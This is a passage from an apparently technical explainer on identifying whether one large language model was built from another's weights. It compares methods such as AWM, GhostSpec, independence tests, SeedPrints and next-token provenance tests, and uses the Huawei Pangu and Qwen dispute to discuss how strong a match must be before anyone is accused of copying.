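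GhostSpec scored the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Sheared-LLaMA at 0.889 against Llama 2, where direct cosine had scored it at 0. It scored Llemma at 0.953 and the rearranged copy at 0.976. Over 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of true derivatives that a method finds with the share of its reported matches that are correct. The 0.987 figure is somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on those same 55 pairs. They did the same for the rival methods, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the figure itself.

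Some of GhostSpec's scores for separate model families are worryingly high. Llama 2 13B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78, not far below the 0.87 between Qwen2.5-14B and the coding model built on it. The same chart shows 0.93 for Qwen2.5-14B and Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, whose relationship is in dispute. The scores are likely this high because singular values record how much a matrix stretches its inputs but not in which directions, so two models can have similar singular values even if their matrices do quite different things.

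### Putting the weights back in order

AWM, short for "accurate weight-matrix fingerprint", keeps the directions. It first undoes any reordering, then compares the query and key matrices themselves.

The embeddings reveal the order. Each column of an embedding table holds one coordinate of the hidden state for every token. If somebody has reordered the hidden state, the columns are in a new order, but each one still resembles its original. AWM takes the tokens that both models know and computes C(*k*, *l*), the cosine between column *k* of one model and column *l* of the other. It then looks for the one-to-one pairing π that makes this total as large as possible:

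|C(1, π(1))| + |C(2, π(2))| + … + |C(*n*, π(*n*))|

Pairing the columns is an assignment problem, like giving each of *n* workers a different job so that total output is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly. The pairing uses absolute values of the cosines because a disguise may have flipped some signs, and a negative cosine between paired columns shows which ones. The two models need only about 100 tokens in common.

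With the coordinates back in order, rotations inside attention are the remaining problem. AWM handles them with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Take the query matrix from a layer of each model, arranged with one row per hidden coordinate, and call them X and Y. The product XXᵀ is a table of how strongly each row of X resembles every other row. Compute the same table for Y, centre both by subtracting their row and column averages, and take the cosine between them:

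CKA(X, Y) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (|A| × |B|)

A and B are the centred tables, and ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Rotating X into XU makes no difference, because XU(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying X by a constant scales A, but the division cancels the effect.

The diagonal entries of each table compare each row with itself. They are large in any model, so they raise the score even when two models are unrelated. AWM uses an "unbiased" version of CKA that leaves these entries out and corrects for the omission. Its final score is the average size of the CKA values over the query and key matrices of all layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM solves another assignment problem to pair the layers. The whole comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

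The kinds of disguise that Zeng and colleagues analyse don't lower the similarity score. Reordering the hidden state only reorders the table of cosines, and the best pairing changes to match. They applied each rearrangement to five well-known models and got a similarity of 100% every time.

### The test on 150 pairs

Retraining is harder to deal with because it really changes the model. Zeng and colleagues collected 60 pairs of a base model and a known derivative, ten for each of six kinds of modification. For comparison, they took ten independent models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion, and paired each model with every other model of its size, giving 90 unrelated pairs.

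The unrelated pairs had an average similarity of 0.49% for the smaller models and 0.26% for the larger ones, and the highest was 1.5%. All 60 derivatives scored higher than any of the 90 unrelated pairs. The table shows how many derivatives each method could recognise with a false positive rate of at most 1%. With only 90 unrelated pairs, that allows no false positives.

| Modification | AWM | HuRef | Standard deviations | REEF |
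|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Long further training | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Conversion to a mixture of experts | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Adding images, video or sound | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Pruning | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| All 60 derivatives | 60 | 52 | 45 | 18 |

The standard-deviation method compares how widely the attention weights spread from layer to layer. REEF compares hidden states instead of weights. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. It is 1 for AWM, 0.957 for both HuRef and the standard-deviation method, and 0.778 for REEF.

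Zeng and colleagues also report how far each derivative lies from the unrelated pairs:

|Z| = |score − average unrelated score| / standard deviation of unrelated scores

Qwen2.5-Coder had the longest further training, 5.5 trillion tokens on top of Qwen2.5-7B. HuRef gave the pair a |Z| of 0.57, similar to that of an unrelated pair, while AWM gave it 135. An unaltered copy would get about 355.

The weakest true match was between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, with a |Z| of 12.14. The next weakest, for Llama-3.2-3B, was 106. Meta pruned both Llama-3.2 models and then trained them partly on a larger Llama model's outputs, which probably replaced much of what the pruning had left. The |Z| of 12.14 is large mainly because the scores for unrelated pairs vary so little. Llama-3.2-1B's similarity to its parent, calculated from the published figures, is only about 3.8%, against a maximum of 1.5% for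 unrelated pairs.

Results from Chen and colleagues, who ran AWM on other models, make that gap less reassuring. Their 27 pairs from different developers all scored below 1%, which supports the claim that false matches are rare. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two sizes of model in the same series, scored 8.4%, more than twice as much as Llama-3.2-1B and its parent. The two Qwen models may share some weights, or similar training might produce a score that high without any copying. Until the cause is known, an AWM score of a few percent is a reason to investigate but does not prove descent.

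The two groups classify one relationship differently. Chen and colleagues treat Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B as members of the same series, and the pair scored 67%. Zeng and colleagues list a fine-tuned Mixtral among Mistral-7B's descendants. A score of 67% would be very hard to explain without shared weights, so Zeng and colleagues' label seems better.

### Why similar hidden states are weaker evidence

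*REEF* (2024) gives two models the same prompts, records their hidden states, and compares these with CKA. This works even when the matrices have different shapes, and long retraining may leave the hidden states more alike than the weights. But in Tang and colleagues' test, REEF classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related at a threshold of 0.5.

Part of the problem is that ordinary CKA is biased. REEF uses 200 prompts, while a hidden state may have thousands of coordinates. Tang and colleagues generated two sets of purely random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 coordinates. Their similarity was 0.976 under ordinary CKA and 0.001 under the unbiased version.

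Correcting the bias isn't enough, because seven separately developed models still had similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. When Tang and colleagues kept the models' designs but replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training must make the models more alike. Models trained on similar text seem to learn similar ways of representing it. One small Qwen3 model was slightly closer to a separate Qwen2.5 model than to its own fine-tuned version.

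Shared training data can mislead weight-based methods as well. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compares true descendants of a base model with decoys that started from different random initial weights but were later trained on the same text as the descendants. It reports that earlier fingerprints, including HuRef, largely tracked similarity in training data rather than ancestry. Its proposed fingerprint, tied to the random initial weights, identified the true descendants on both datasets tested.

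Tang and colleagues also observe the model as it runs, but they measure how strongly each layer changes the hidden state, how that changes from one layer to the next, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. These are all lengths, so reordering the coordinates doesn't affect them. With a threshold of 0.5, the method correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. They didn't compare it with AWM or GhostSpec, so it's unclear whether it improves on either.

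### Removing what all trained models share

Two papers from August 2026 go back to the weights. Thakur and Khoury use the product from the two-unit example, M = W_out W_in, for each layer's feed-forward part. In most current models, a layer adds a correction to the hidden state and doesn't replace it. Thakur and Khoury find that training then gives M a part proportional to the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Unrelated models have this part too, so they subtract it:

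R = M − (tr(M) / *d*) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, *d* is the number of coordinates in the hidden state, and I is the identity matrix. What remains after the subtraction is called a centred residual signature. The final score is the average cosine between the two models' signatures, after matching up the layers. Among small GPT-2-style models trained independently, the subtraction reduced the average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015.

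Compared with Llama 2 7B, the official chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had far more additional training, scored 0.336, still well above the seven independent models of the same design, which scored 0.0004 or less. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the feed-forward units of derivatives from four model families. Direct cosine similarity fell by more than 93% each time, but their score didn't noticeably change.

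The method applies to fewer cases than AWM. Both models must have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size, which rules out Sheared-LLaMA and any other model whose shape has changed. Thakur and Khoury also acknowledge that rotating the hidden state would defeat the signature, but they argue that the normalisation step in common models prevents this. They seem to overlook reordering, which is mathematically a rotation of this kind. Zeng and colleagues prove that normalisation allows it. Aligning the embeddings first, as AWM does, should fix this.

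Thakur and Khoury also tried to erase the signature by training against it. In a small network, this lowered the score to the level of an unrelated model with a 1.5% loss in performance, and reliably below that level with a 12% loss. Wang and colleagues found it difficult to change GhostSpec's singular values much without harming the model, but they give no figures. A thief might readily accept a 1.5% loss, but nobody has yet shown how much performance a large model would lose in such an attack.

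### Measuring the degree of relationship

To separate their three degrees of relationship, Chen and colleagues start with a coarse measure called Trace. It reduces each matrix to the square root of the sum of its squared singular values (equivalently, of its squared entries), then correlates the two models' layer-by-layer values. The correlation averaged 0.311 for models from different developers and 0.650 for different sizes in one series, and was at least 0.997 for every pair built on the same base.

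The gap between 0.930, the highest score within a series, and 0.997 helps to identify a shared base. The lower boundary, between models in the same series and independent ones, is less certain. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.850 for Trace and 0.256 for AWM at telling these apart, but the AWM scores they list for individual pairs give an AUC of about 0.72. They also report that Trace falls from 0.617 to 0.029 for two Gemma models after tiny random noise is added, which should hardly affect the length of a matrix. The published numbers may contain errors. In any case, a low AWM score for two sizes of the same series isn't a failure if the developer trained them separately, because neither then descends from the other.

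For models that do share a base, Chen and colleagues add a finer measure, subspace alignment. It takes the 256 most important directions of each matrix and measures how far they have turned. If U and W hold these directions for the two models, the singular values of UᵀW are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. The score averages the three smallest values, which come from the layers that have turned most, so it reacts to even local changes. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 5,200 examples scored 0.976 against its base, and one fine-tuned on 52,000 scored 0.889. Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 0.814.

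This could help when a company admits using somebody's model but claims to have done substantial work on it. However, the measure works only on models with identical architectures, and changes other than training can also lower it. Compressing Qwen2.5-7B to four bits per weight, without any further training, reduced its alignment with the original to 0.357.

### Distilled models

None of these methods can link a distilled model to its teacher if the model starts from random weights, because it inherits none of the teacher's weights. The students that Thakur and Khoury trained this way moved closer to their teachers' behaviour, but their average lineage score was 0.002, about the same as the 0.003 for independent models.

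You can't tell which case applies from the word "distilled" in a model's name. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, but it began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen and colleagues' Trace score between it and that base is 0.999. Weight comparison can identify Alibaba's contribution but not DeepSeek's.

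## How strong must a match be to support an accusation?

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE for anyone to download, as Zhang (2025) reports in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In the paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, that is, expanded its weights into a mixture of experts and trained the result further.

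Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, but the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, still has a copy, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

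### The Pangu comparison

The accusation rested mainly on one similarity score, from the standard-deviation method that Zeng and colleagues later compared with AWM. Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's Q, K, V and O matrices. A model with *n* layers gives a list of *n* numbers for each kind of matrix. They rescaled every list to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then correlated the two models' lists:

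r = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / n

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the rescaled values at layer *i*. The result is 1 when the two lists rise and fall together exactly, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches its list to the length of the other.

Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored an average of 0.927 (0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O). In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

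This method reduces billions of weights to four short curves, and unrelated curves can easily look alike. Suppose the spreads in one four-layer model are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and in another they are 10, 12, 13 and 15. The correlation is 0.99, simply because both lists rise with depth. Judging a match therefore requires knowing how often models from separate developers have similar curves, and the comparison group provides little evidence of this. Besides Pangu, Yoon and colleagues list nine Qwen models, three from the Llama 3.1 family and OLMoE.

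Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues describe as natural variation among models from one developer. If none of those models share weights, similar training alone can produce a score almost as high as Pangu's. Any that do share weights don't belong in a baseline for unrelated models.

Yoon and colleagues also checked several known derivatives, including a Qwen mixture of experts that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller model, and found closely matching curves. These checks show that copying produces a high score, but supporting an accusation also requires evidence that a high score rarely occurs without copying.

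Later tests of the method gave mixed results. In the AWM benchmark, it caught 75% of the derivatives. But the scores of unrelated pairs varied so much that fine-tuned models, which keep almost exactly their parent's curves, scored on average only 1.5 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. Even a perfect match would hardly stand out more, because a correlation can't exceed 1. With AWM, the same gap was 354 standard deviations.

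In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and found that the standard-deviation method made errors in both directions. They trained two models on the same web text from different random starting weights, then trained one further on children's stories. The method gave this pair 0.950, higher than Pangu's score, although neither model descended from the other. It gave only 0.489 to a model and a descendant made by training it further on computer code.

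These models had only 12 layers, and Yoon and colleagues themselves advise caution with models that have fewer than a billion parameters. On a benchmark of 58 released models, Tong and colleagues found that the method separated derivatives from other models almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. The method seems reasonable for screening for ordinary derivatives, but a score of 0.927 was too weak to support a public accusation.

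GhostSpec's score of 0.93 for the same two models is only partly independent of the other method's result, because singular values also depend on how widely the weights spread. HonestAGI's other evidence was a notice in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025). Huawei replied that it uses open-source code and follows the licences. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a company can do that and still train its own weights.

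### A reanalysis using the embeddings

Better evidence came from a method that compares the models' embeddings. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, take the tokens that both models know and find the rotation that best carries one embedding table onto the other. They then find the reordering of coordinates closest to that rotation and measure the agreement with a number *c*. For two identical tables, *c* equals *n*, the number of coordinates. Their estimate of the probability of so close an agreement by chance is

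p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor *n*!, the number of possible orderings of *n* coordinates, corrects for having picked the best ordering. With 896 coordinates, *c* has to exceed about 102 to count as evidence. At *c* = 179.6, *p* is around 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

Those numbers come from an experiment in replacing a model's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), which is relevant to the dispute because Pangu and Qwen use different tokenizers. Zhang and Goldstein took a small Qwen model, deleted its embeddings, and trained it with another developer's tokenizer. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the test found nothing significant. After 3.3 billion it gave the 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ above, and by 4.8 billion it matched all 896 coordinates correctly. Apparently the rest of the network pulls new embeddings back into the old arrangement. A new tokenizer would therefore not hide a model's descent for long.

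They also trained four models from two random starting points on two datasets. Two models matched if and only if they had the same starting point, regardless of whether they were trained on the same data.

The August 2025 version of *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* reported a *p*-value of 10^−3,222,373 for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B and concluded that their weights had a common source. The February 2026 version is more cautious and lists Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

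The exponent can't be taken literally, because the formula assumes that unrelated tables are oriented completely at random relative to each other. Zhang and Goldstein prove this for a table of fresh random numbers but not for a trained one. The chance that somebody loaded the wrong file or made a programming error is also far greater than any such *p*. Tong and colleagues treat values below about 10⁻²⁰ as equally decisive, which seems sensible.

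Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the four curves. Training on similar data may give two models similar curves, but there is no reason to expect it to put thousands of coordinates in the same order. If the result holds up, it is hard to reconcile with Huawei's statement. It still doesn't show that Pangu came from Qwen2.5-14B, because the test is symmetric and both models could descend from a third.

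### Shuffling the hidden units

Zhang and Goldstein's *p* is a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. In an accusation of copying, the natural null hypothesis is that the two models are unrelated. The difficulty is working out what scores to expect from unrelated models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to do this without collecting a comparison group of other models.

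Their method uses the fact that swapping a network's hidden units doesn't change its output. A network starts with random weights, and training normally applies the same rule to every unit. If units 1 and 2 had started with each other's random weights, training would have produced the same model with those units swapped. Heron's training was therefore just as likely to produce a shuffled copy of Heron as Heron itself.

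If somebody trained Nightjar independently, it has no reason to be closer to the real Heron than to the shuffled copies. If Nightjar is a fine-tune of Heron, its units are still in Heron's order, and the real Heron will be much closer than any of the copies. The test makes *T* shuffled copies and counts how many are at least as similar to Nightjar as the real Heron is. Calling that count *k*, and leaving aside ties, the p-value is

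p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

For independent models, each of the *T* + 1 versions has the same chance of coming first, so the p-value is exact whatever data the models trained on. The measure of similarity can be crude. Zhu and colleagues used the ordinary distance between the weights, which earlier researchers had dismissed because some related models are further apart than some unrelated ones. Comparing each distance with the distances for shuffled copies solves this problem.

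The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100 = 0.01, when *k* = 0. Llama 2 and its fine-tune Vicuna get 0.01, and so would two identical files. An unrelated pair also gets 0.01 one time in 100, so testing 141 unrelated pairs should produce one or two such results by luck. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles, with a full comparison of the weights for each.

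Zhu and colleagues avoid this by matching the units directly. For each layer, they pair every hidden unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. In a fine-tune, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In an independent model, every pairing is equally likely. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

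r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (h × (h² − 1))

where *h* is the number of units. With five units, of which only the last two have changed places, the squared differences add up to 2 and r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Statisticians know how this number behaves for random pairings, so it converts directly into a p-value without any shuffling.

The test then combines the layers' p-values using Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Weak evidence from many layers can add up to strong evidence. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about two in 100 million.

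### What the independence tests found

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. The matching test gave all 69 p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. These included pairs with Llemma, which had trained on 750 billion further tokens. Unrelated models compared with Llama 2 got ordinary p-values, such as 0.36 and 0.60. Comparing the models' output probabilities was much less reliable. It placed Llama 2 closer to the original Llama, an independent model, than to CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2.

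The proof makes assumptions about only one of the two models, so a developer who knows how it trained Heron can trust a low p-value without knowing how Nightjar was made. The main assumption is that training treated all hidden units alike, which the usual training algorithms do. A thief can easily defeat the test by shuffling Nightjar's units, but this leads to a missed copy, not a false accusation.

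Zhu and colleagues designed another test, the robust test, to catch shuffled copies. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of input weights, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies their results. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets, or the model stops working properly. The test pairs the units of the two models being compared, once by their gate values and again by their up values, then checks whether the two pairings agree. They should agree if one model is a disguised copy of the other, whatever order the units are in. The test also works on models of different shapes, and it can show which layers of a large model somebody used to build a smaller one.

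However, the robust test lacks a proof, so its result only resembles a p-value. The results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, and the results for all the related pairs were practically 0.

As a harder check, Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests on the pair at four stages of training. One of the 16 results was below 0.05, a common cutoff in science, and chance alone would produce about one. But the robust test's results fell at every stage, from 0.809 to 0.443, 0.343 and finally 0.027, the one result below the cutoff. Four random numbers come out in descending order one time in 24, so this may well be luck, but it would be worth continuing the experiment beyond 18 billion tokens.

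In all of these tests, "independent" means only that two models started from separate random weights. They count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers. Two models could also look related without any copying if their developers ran the same public code with the same random seed, and so began with the same weights. Other exact tests look for traces of the training data, but they require the developer's data, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes its own test as costly to run.

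### Traces of the random starting point

Tong and colleagues' SeedPrints method looks for traces of a model's starting weights in its behaviour. Even before training, a language model predicts some tokens more often than others. When Tong and colleagues gave an untrained model random inputs, about 20% of the tokens accounted for its predictions on 80% of the inputs, and a model initialised with a different seed favoured different tokens. Training overwrites most of this pattern, and the average correlation between a trained model's token preferences and its initial ones was only about 0.006, though consistently above the level for random numbers.

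To detect the trace, SeedPrints gives both models the same random inputs, finds the outputs that each model favors least on average, and keeps those common to both. For each of these outputs, it ranks the inputs by how strongly each model favors that output in response, and measures how well the two models' rankings agree. It then tests whether the rankings agree more than two sets of random numbers would, and reports a shared origin if the p-value is below 0.01.

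In the experiments with children's stories and code, SeedPrints correctly classified all four pairs, including the two that the standard-deviation method got wrong. It also distinguished models that started from different seeds but trained on the same data in the same order. But the trace weakens with heavy retraining. The p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for Llama 2 and Vicuna, but 0.002 for Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which had trained on 500 billion further tokens.

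A p-value of 0.002 is weak evidence for an accusation, especially because the null hypothesis here describes random numbers, not real unrelated models. If training gives all language models even a slight common tendency, unrelated models could agree more than random numbers do. Tong and colleagues' controls suggest this isn't a large problem, but most of those controls are small models. Zhang and Goldstein list SeedPrints as unable to compare models with different tokenizers, which would rule out using it on Pangu and Qwen.

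### Why a 1% error rate can mean mostly false accusations

The chance that a model was copied depends on how common copies are among the models tested, as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean a 99% chance of copying. Suppose someone scans a million unrelated models and 1,000 copies of Heron with a detector that catches every copy and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags all 1,000 copies and 10,000 unrelated models, so only about 9% of the flagged models are copies.

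The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds of copying after the test = odds before the test × (share of copies flagged / false positive rate)

In the scan, the odds of copying before the test are 1 to 1,000. A match multiplies them by 1/0.01 = 100, which gives 1 to 10, or a 9% probability of copying. If an investigator already has other good evidence against one particular model, such as a former employee's account, and thinks copying is as likely as not, the same result raises the odds from even to 100 to 1, or about 99%.

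An accuser who tests a single model because of independent evidence can therefore rely on a weaker match than one who searches thousands of models and reports the closest. A search across Hugging Face would need a very low false-match rate. Checking 2.9 million repositories against modelDNA's 37 base models takes about 107 million comparisons, so even one false match per million comparisons would produce about 107 false matches.

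A search can still be a good way to find suspects, provided that investigators check each flagged match with a second test before accusing anyone. The second test should rest on different evidence, because two methods that both measure the spread of the weights would tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a perfect benchmark score leaves open

Published benchmarks are too small to show that a method's error rate is low enough for such a search. If a detector's true false positive rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 unrelated pairs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a clean result on 100 pairs can't rule out a rate of nearly 3% with the usual 95% confidence. A convenient approximation for *n* pairs without an error is

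highest plausible false positive rate ≈ 3 / n

For the 90 unrelated pairs that Zeng and colleagues used to test AWM, this gives about 3.3%, and for modelDNA's 107 pairs, 2.8%. Either method's actual rate could be lower. AWM's unrelated pairs all scored far below most of the true derivatives, which is a reason to expect a much lower rate. But showing that a rate is below one in 10,000 by counting errors would take about 30,000 unrelated pairs without a mistake.

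Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats the pairs as independent when many of them share a model. AWM's 90 pairs come from only 20 models, and about 245 models would be enough to make 30,000 pairs. If one kind of training produces false matches and none of those models was trained that way, the benchmark won't reveal the problem, however many pairs it includes.

The choice of unrelated models may therefore matter more than their number. For a suspected copy of Qwen2.5-14B, the most useful comparison would be with models of similar size and date that other developers trained independently on similar data. Telling Qwen from a small model of a different design is a fairly easy test.

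### Thresholds and inconclusive results

An investigator should choose the threshold before looking at the disputed pair, because one who chooses it afterward may set it just below the score that prompted the accusation. Yoon and colleagues gave no numerical threshold for their correlations, so a reader can't tell what score would have cleared Huawei. Zhang and Goldstein set theirs in advance from the formula. They found that any threshold between 0.001 and 10 to the power of −125,105 would have produced the same verdicts on their benchmark. When the verdict depends on the exact threshold, the investigator should call the result inconclusive.

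If investigators decline to give a verdict, some real copies will go unidentified. But a false accusation can seriously damage a developer, and investigators can always run further tests after an inconclusive result.

Failing to find a match doesn't show that a model was trained independently, because replacing the embeddings or shuffling the units can hide a copy from some tests. It is fair to describe such a result as "no evidence of shared weights" but not as proof of independent training.

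### What to publish with an accusation

An accuser should identify the exact files by their hashes and publish the code so that others can repeat the comparison. HonestAGI's authors were hard to identify, and one reportedly claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Their identities matter less because anyone can download both Pangu and Qwen and check the numbers. Removing the analysis was a bigger problem because readers then had to rely on an archived copy.

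The report should also explain why the accuser tested this model and how many others they tested, including those that didn't match. It should give the scores for all the comparison models, the threshold, and the false positive rate with its margin of error. Without these, "0.927" or "p < 0.01" is close to meaningless. The report should also include any methods the accuser tried that found nothing.

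The claim should be no broader than the evidence. A good test can support the claim that two models share weights, but the claim that Huawei copied Qwen also requires evidence about which model came first. The accuser should deal with innocent explanations, such as a common public base or the same random seed, and ask the developer for a response before publishing.

Yoon and colleagues went much further than their evidence when they accused Huawei of "potential fabrication in technical reporting" and wrote that the model's core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct". A correlation between weight matrices can't show what anyone at Huawei knew.

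## What can be shown when only a model's answers are visible?

All the weight comparisons described so far need the suspect model's files. If the company behind Nightjar keeps the files on its own servers and sells access, Heron's developer can only send prompts and read the replies. The company can also add a system prompt (a hidden instruction that opens every conversation), block unusual prompts, reword answers, or send some requests to a different model. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. These are more informative than text alone, but the operator can switch them off.

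Answers can still be useful evidence of a model's origin, because a fine-tuned model keeps many of its parent's response patterns. But unrelated models also give similar answers quite often, because they were trained on much of the same text.

### Comparing the next word

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, propose a test that needs only one token per prompt. The investigator sends both models the same short random prompts and counts how often their next tokens match:

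agreement = matching tokens / prompts

The prompts shouldn't have an obvious continuation. Almost any model will continue "To be or not to" with "be", so a match there isn't evidence that two models share an origin. If the service picks its words partly at random, the investigator can repeat each prompt and take the most common reply.

To find out how often unrelated models agree, the test also compares Nightjar with control models, which do similar work to Heron but can't be Nightjar's ancestors. Suppose that over 3,000 prompts Nightjar agrees with Heron 60% of the time and with the closest of ten controls 55% of the time. To see whether the choice of prompts could have produced this gap by luck, the test divides it by its standard error:

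z = (0.60 − 0.55) / √(2 × 0.575 × 0.425 / 3000) ≈ 3.9

Here 0.575 is the average of the two agreement rates, and 0.425 is one minus that average. A z of 3.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00004.

The investigator repeats this for every control. Ten comparisons are more likely than one to produce a low p-value by chance, so the test applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be no more than 0.05/10, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. It reports descent only if all ten pass. The correction makes the test a little stricter than necessary, because Heron has to beat every control anyway.

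When there are several candidate sources, a second version of the test finds the model that agrees most with Nightjar and checks that it agrees significantly more than all the other candidates and controls. Nikolić and colleagues tried this version on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One had 100 derivatives of ten base models, all with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The other had 383 derivatives, drawn from a pool with 57 base models, all under 1 billion parameters. In the table, precision is the share of reported matches that were correct, and recall is the share of true derivatives that the test found.

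| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagreed most gave similar results with only 500.

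Precision fell as the sample grew because the 5% limit covers only false positives caused by chance in the choice of prompts. If two independent models agree more than the controls do, perhaps because their developers used similar data, a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect, and the test then wrongly classifies one model as descended from the other.

The result therefore depends heavily on the controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four controls, chosen at random, precision dropped to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller models included many specialised ones, and if every control is a general chatbot, two independent coding models can look as if one was derived from the other.

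*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* reports a test that wrongly indicated copying between two independently trained models. Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-1.4b-deduped were trained separately on nearly the same text, with duplicates removed for the second. They agreed on 79.8% of next tokens, while Pythia-1.4b agreed with one of its own fine-tunes on only 77.1%. No control exceeded 64.5%, and the test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two independent models, which looks like strong evidence of copying. A control trained on the same text would have prevented the error, but most developers don't publish their training data, so an investigator often can't tell which controls are needed.

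*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to suspects with several relatives. The method finds a model that is significantly similar to the suspect, sets it aside and repeats the test until no remaining model is significantly similar. The models set aside should include every true source, at a chosen level of confidence. But this method also treats unusual similarity as the sign of descent, so shared training data could presumably cause false matches.

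### Prompts made for one model

Heron's developer can use Heron's weights to find prompts that distinguish it from other models. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this, LLMPrint. It picks two words, say "river" and "lamp", and starts from the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". It then adds a string of tokens and adjusts them until "river" and "lamp" are Heron's two most likely replies, with "river" slightly more likely.

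The lead is small on purpose, because an unrelated model could easily lean the other way. The two words should also be well ahead of all others, so that a fine-tuned copy is still choosing between them. About 300 such prompts make up the fingerprint. If an unrelated model's preferences were coin tosses, it would match Heron's on about 150 of them, with a standard deviation of about 9, and 200 matches would be very hard to explain by luck. Real models aren't coins, so Hu and colleagues measure how often unrelated models match and set the threshold from that:

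threshold = average for unrelated models + z × their standard deviation

The tests covered 463 further-trained and 230 quantized derivatives of five base models. The ranges show how the share of derivatives recognised varied with the base model.

| What the service returns | Further trained | Quantized |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 90–97% | 88–96% |
| Text only | 87–96% | 81–98% |

The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5%. However, the unrelated models were derivatives of the other four bases, so the experiment didn't include anything as difficult as the two Pythia models. Many of the derivatives that LLMPrint missed had deteriorated badly. The missed Mistral derivatives, for example, had lost about 20% in benchmark performance.

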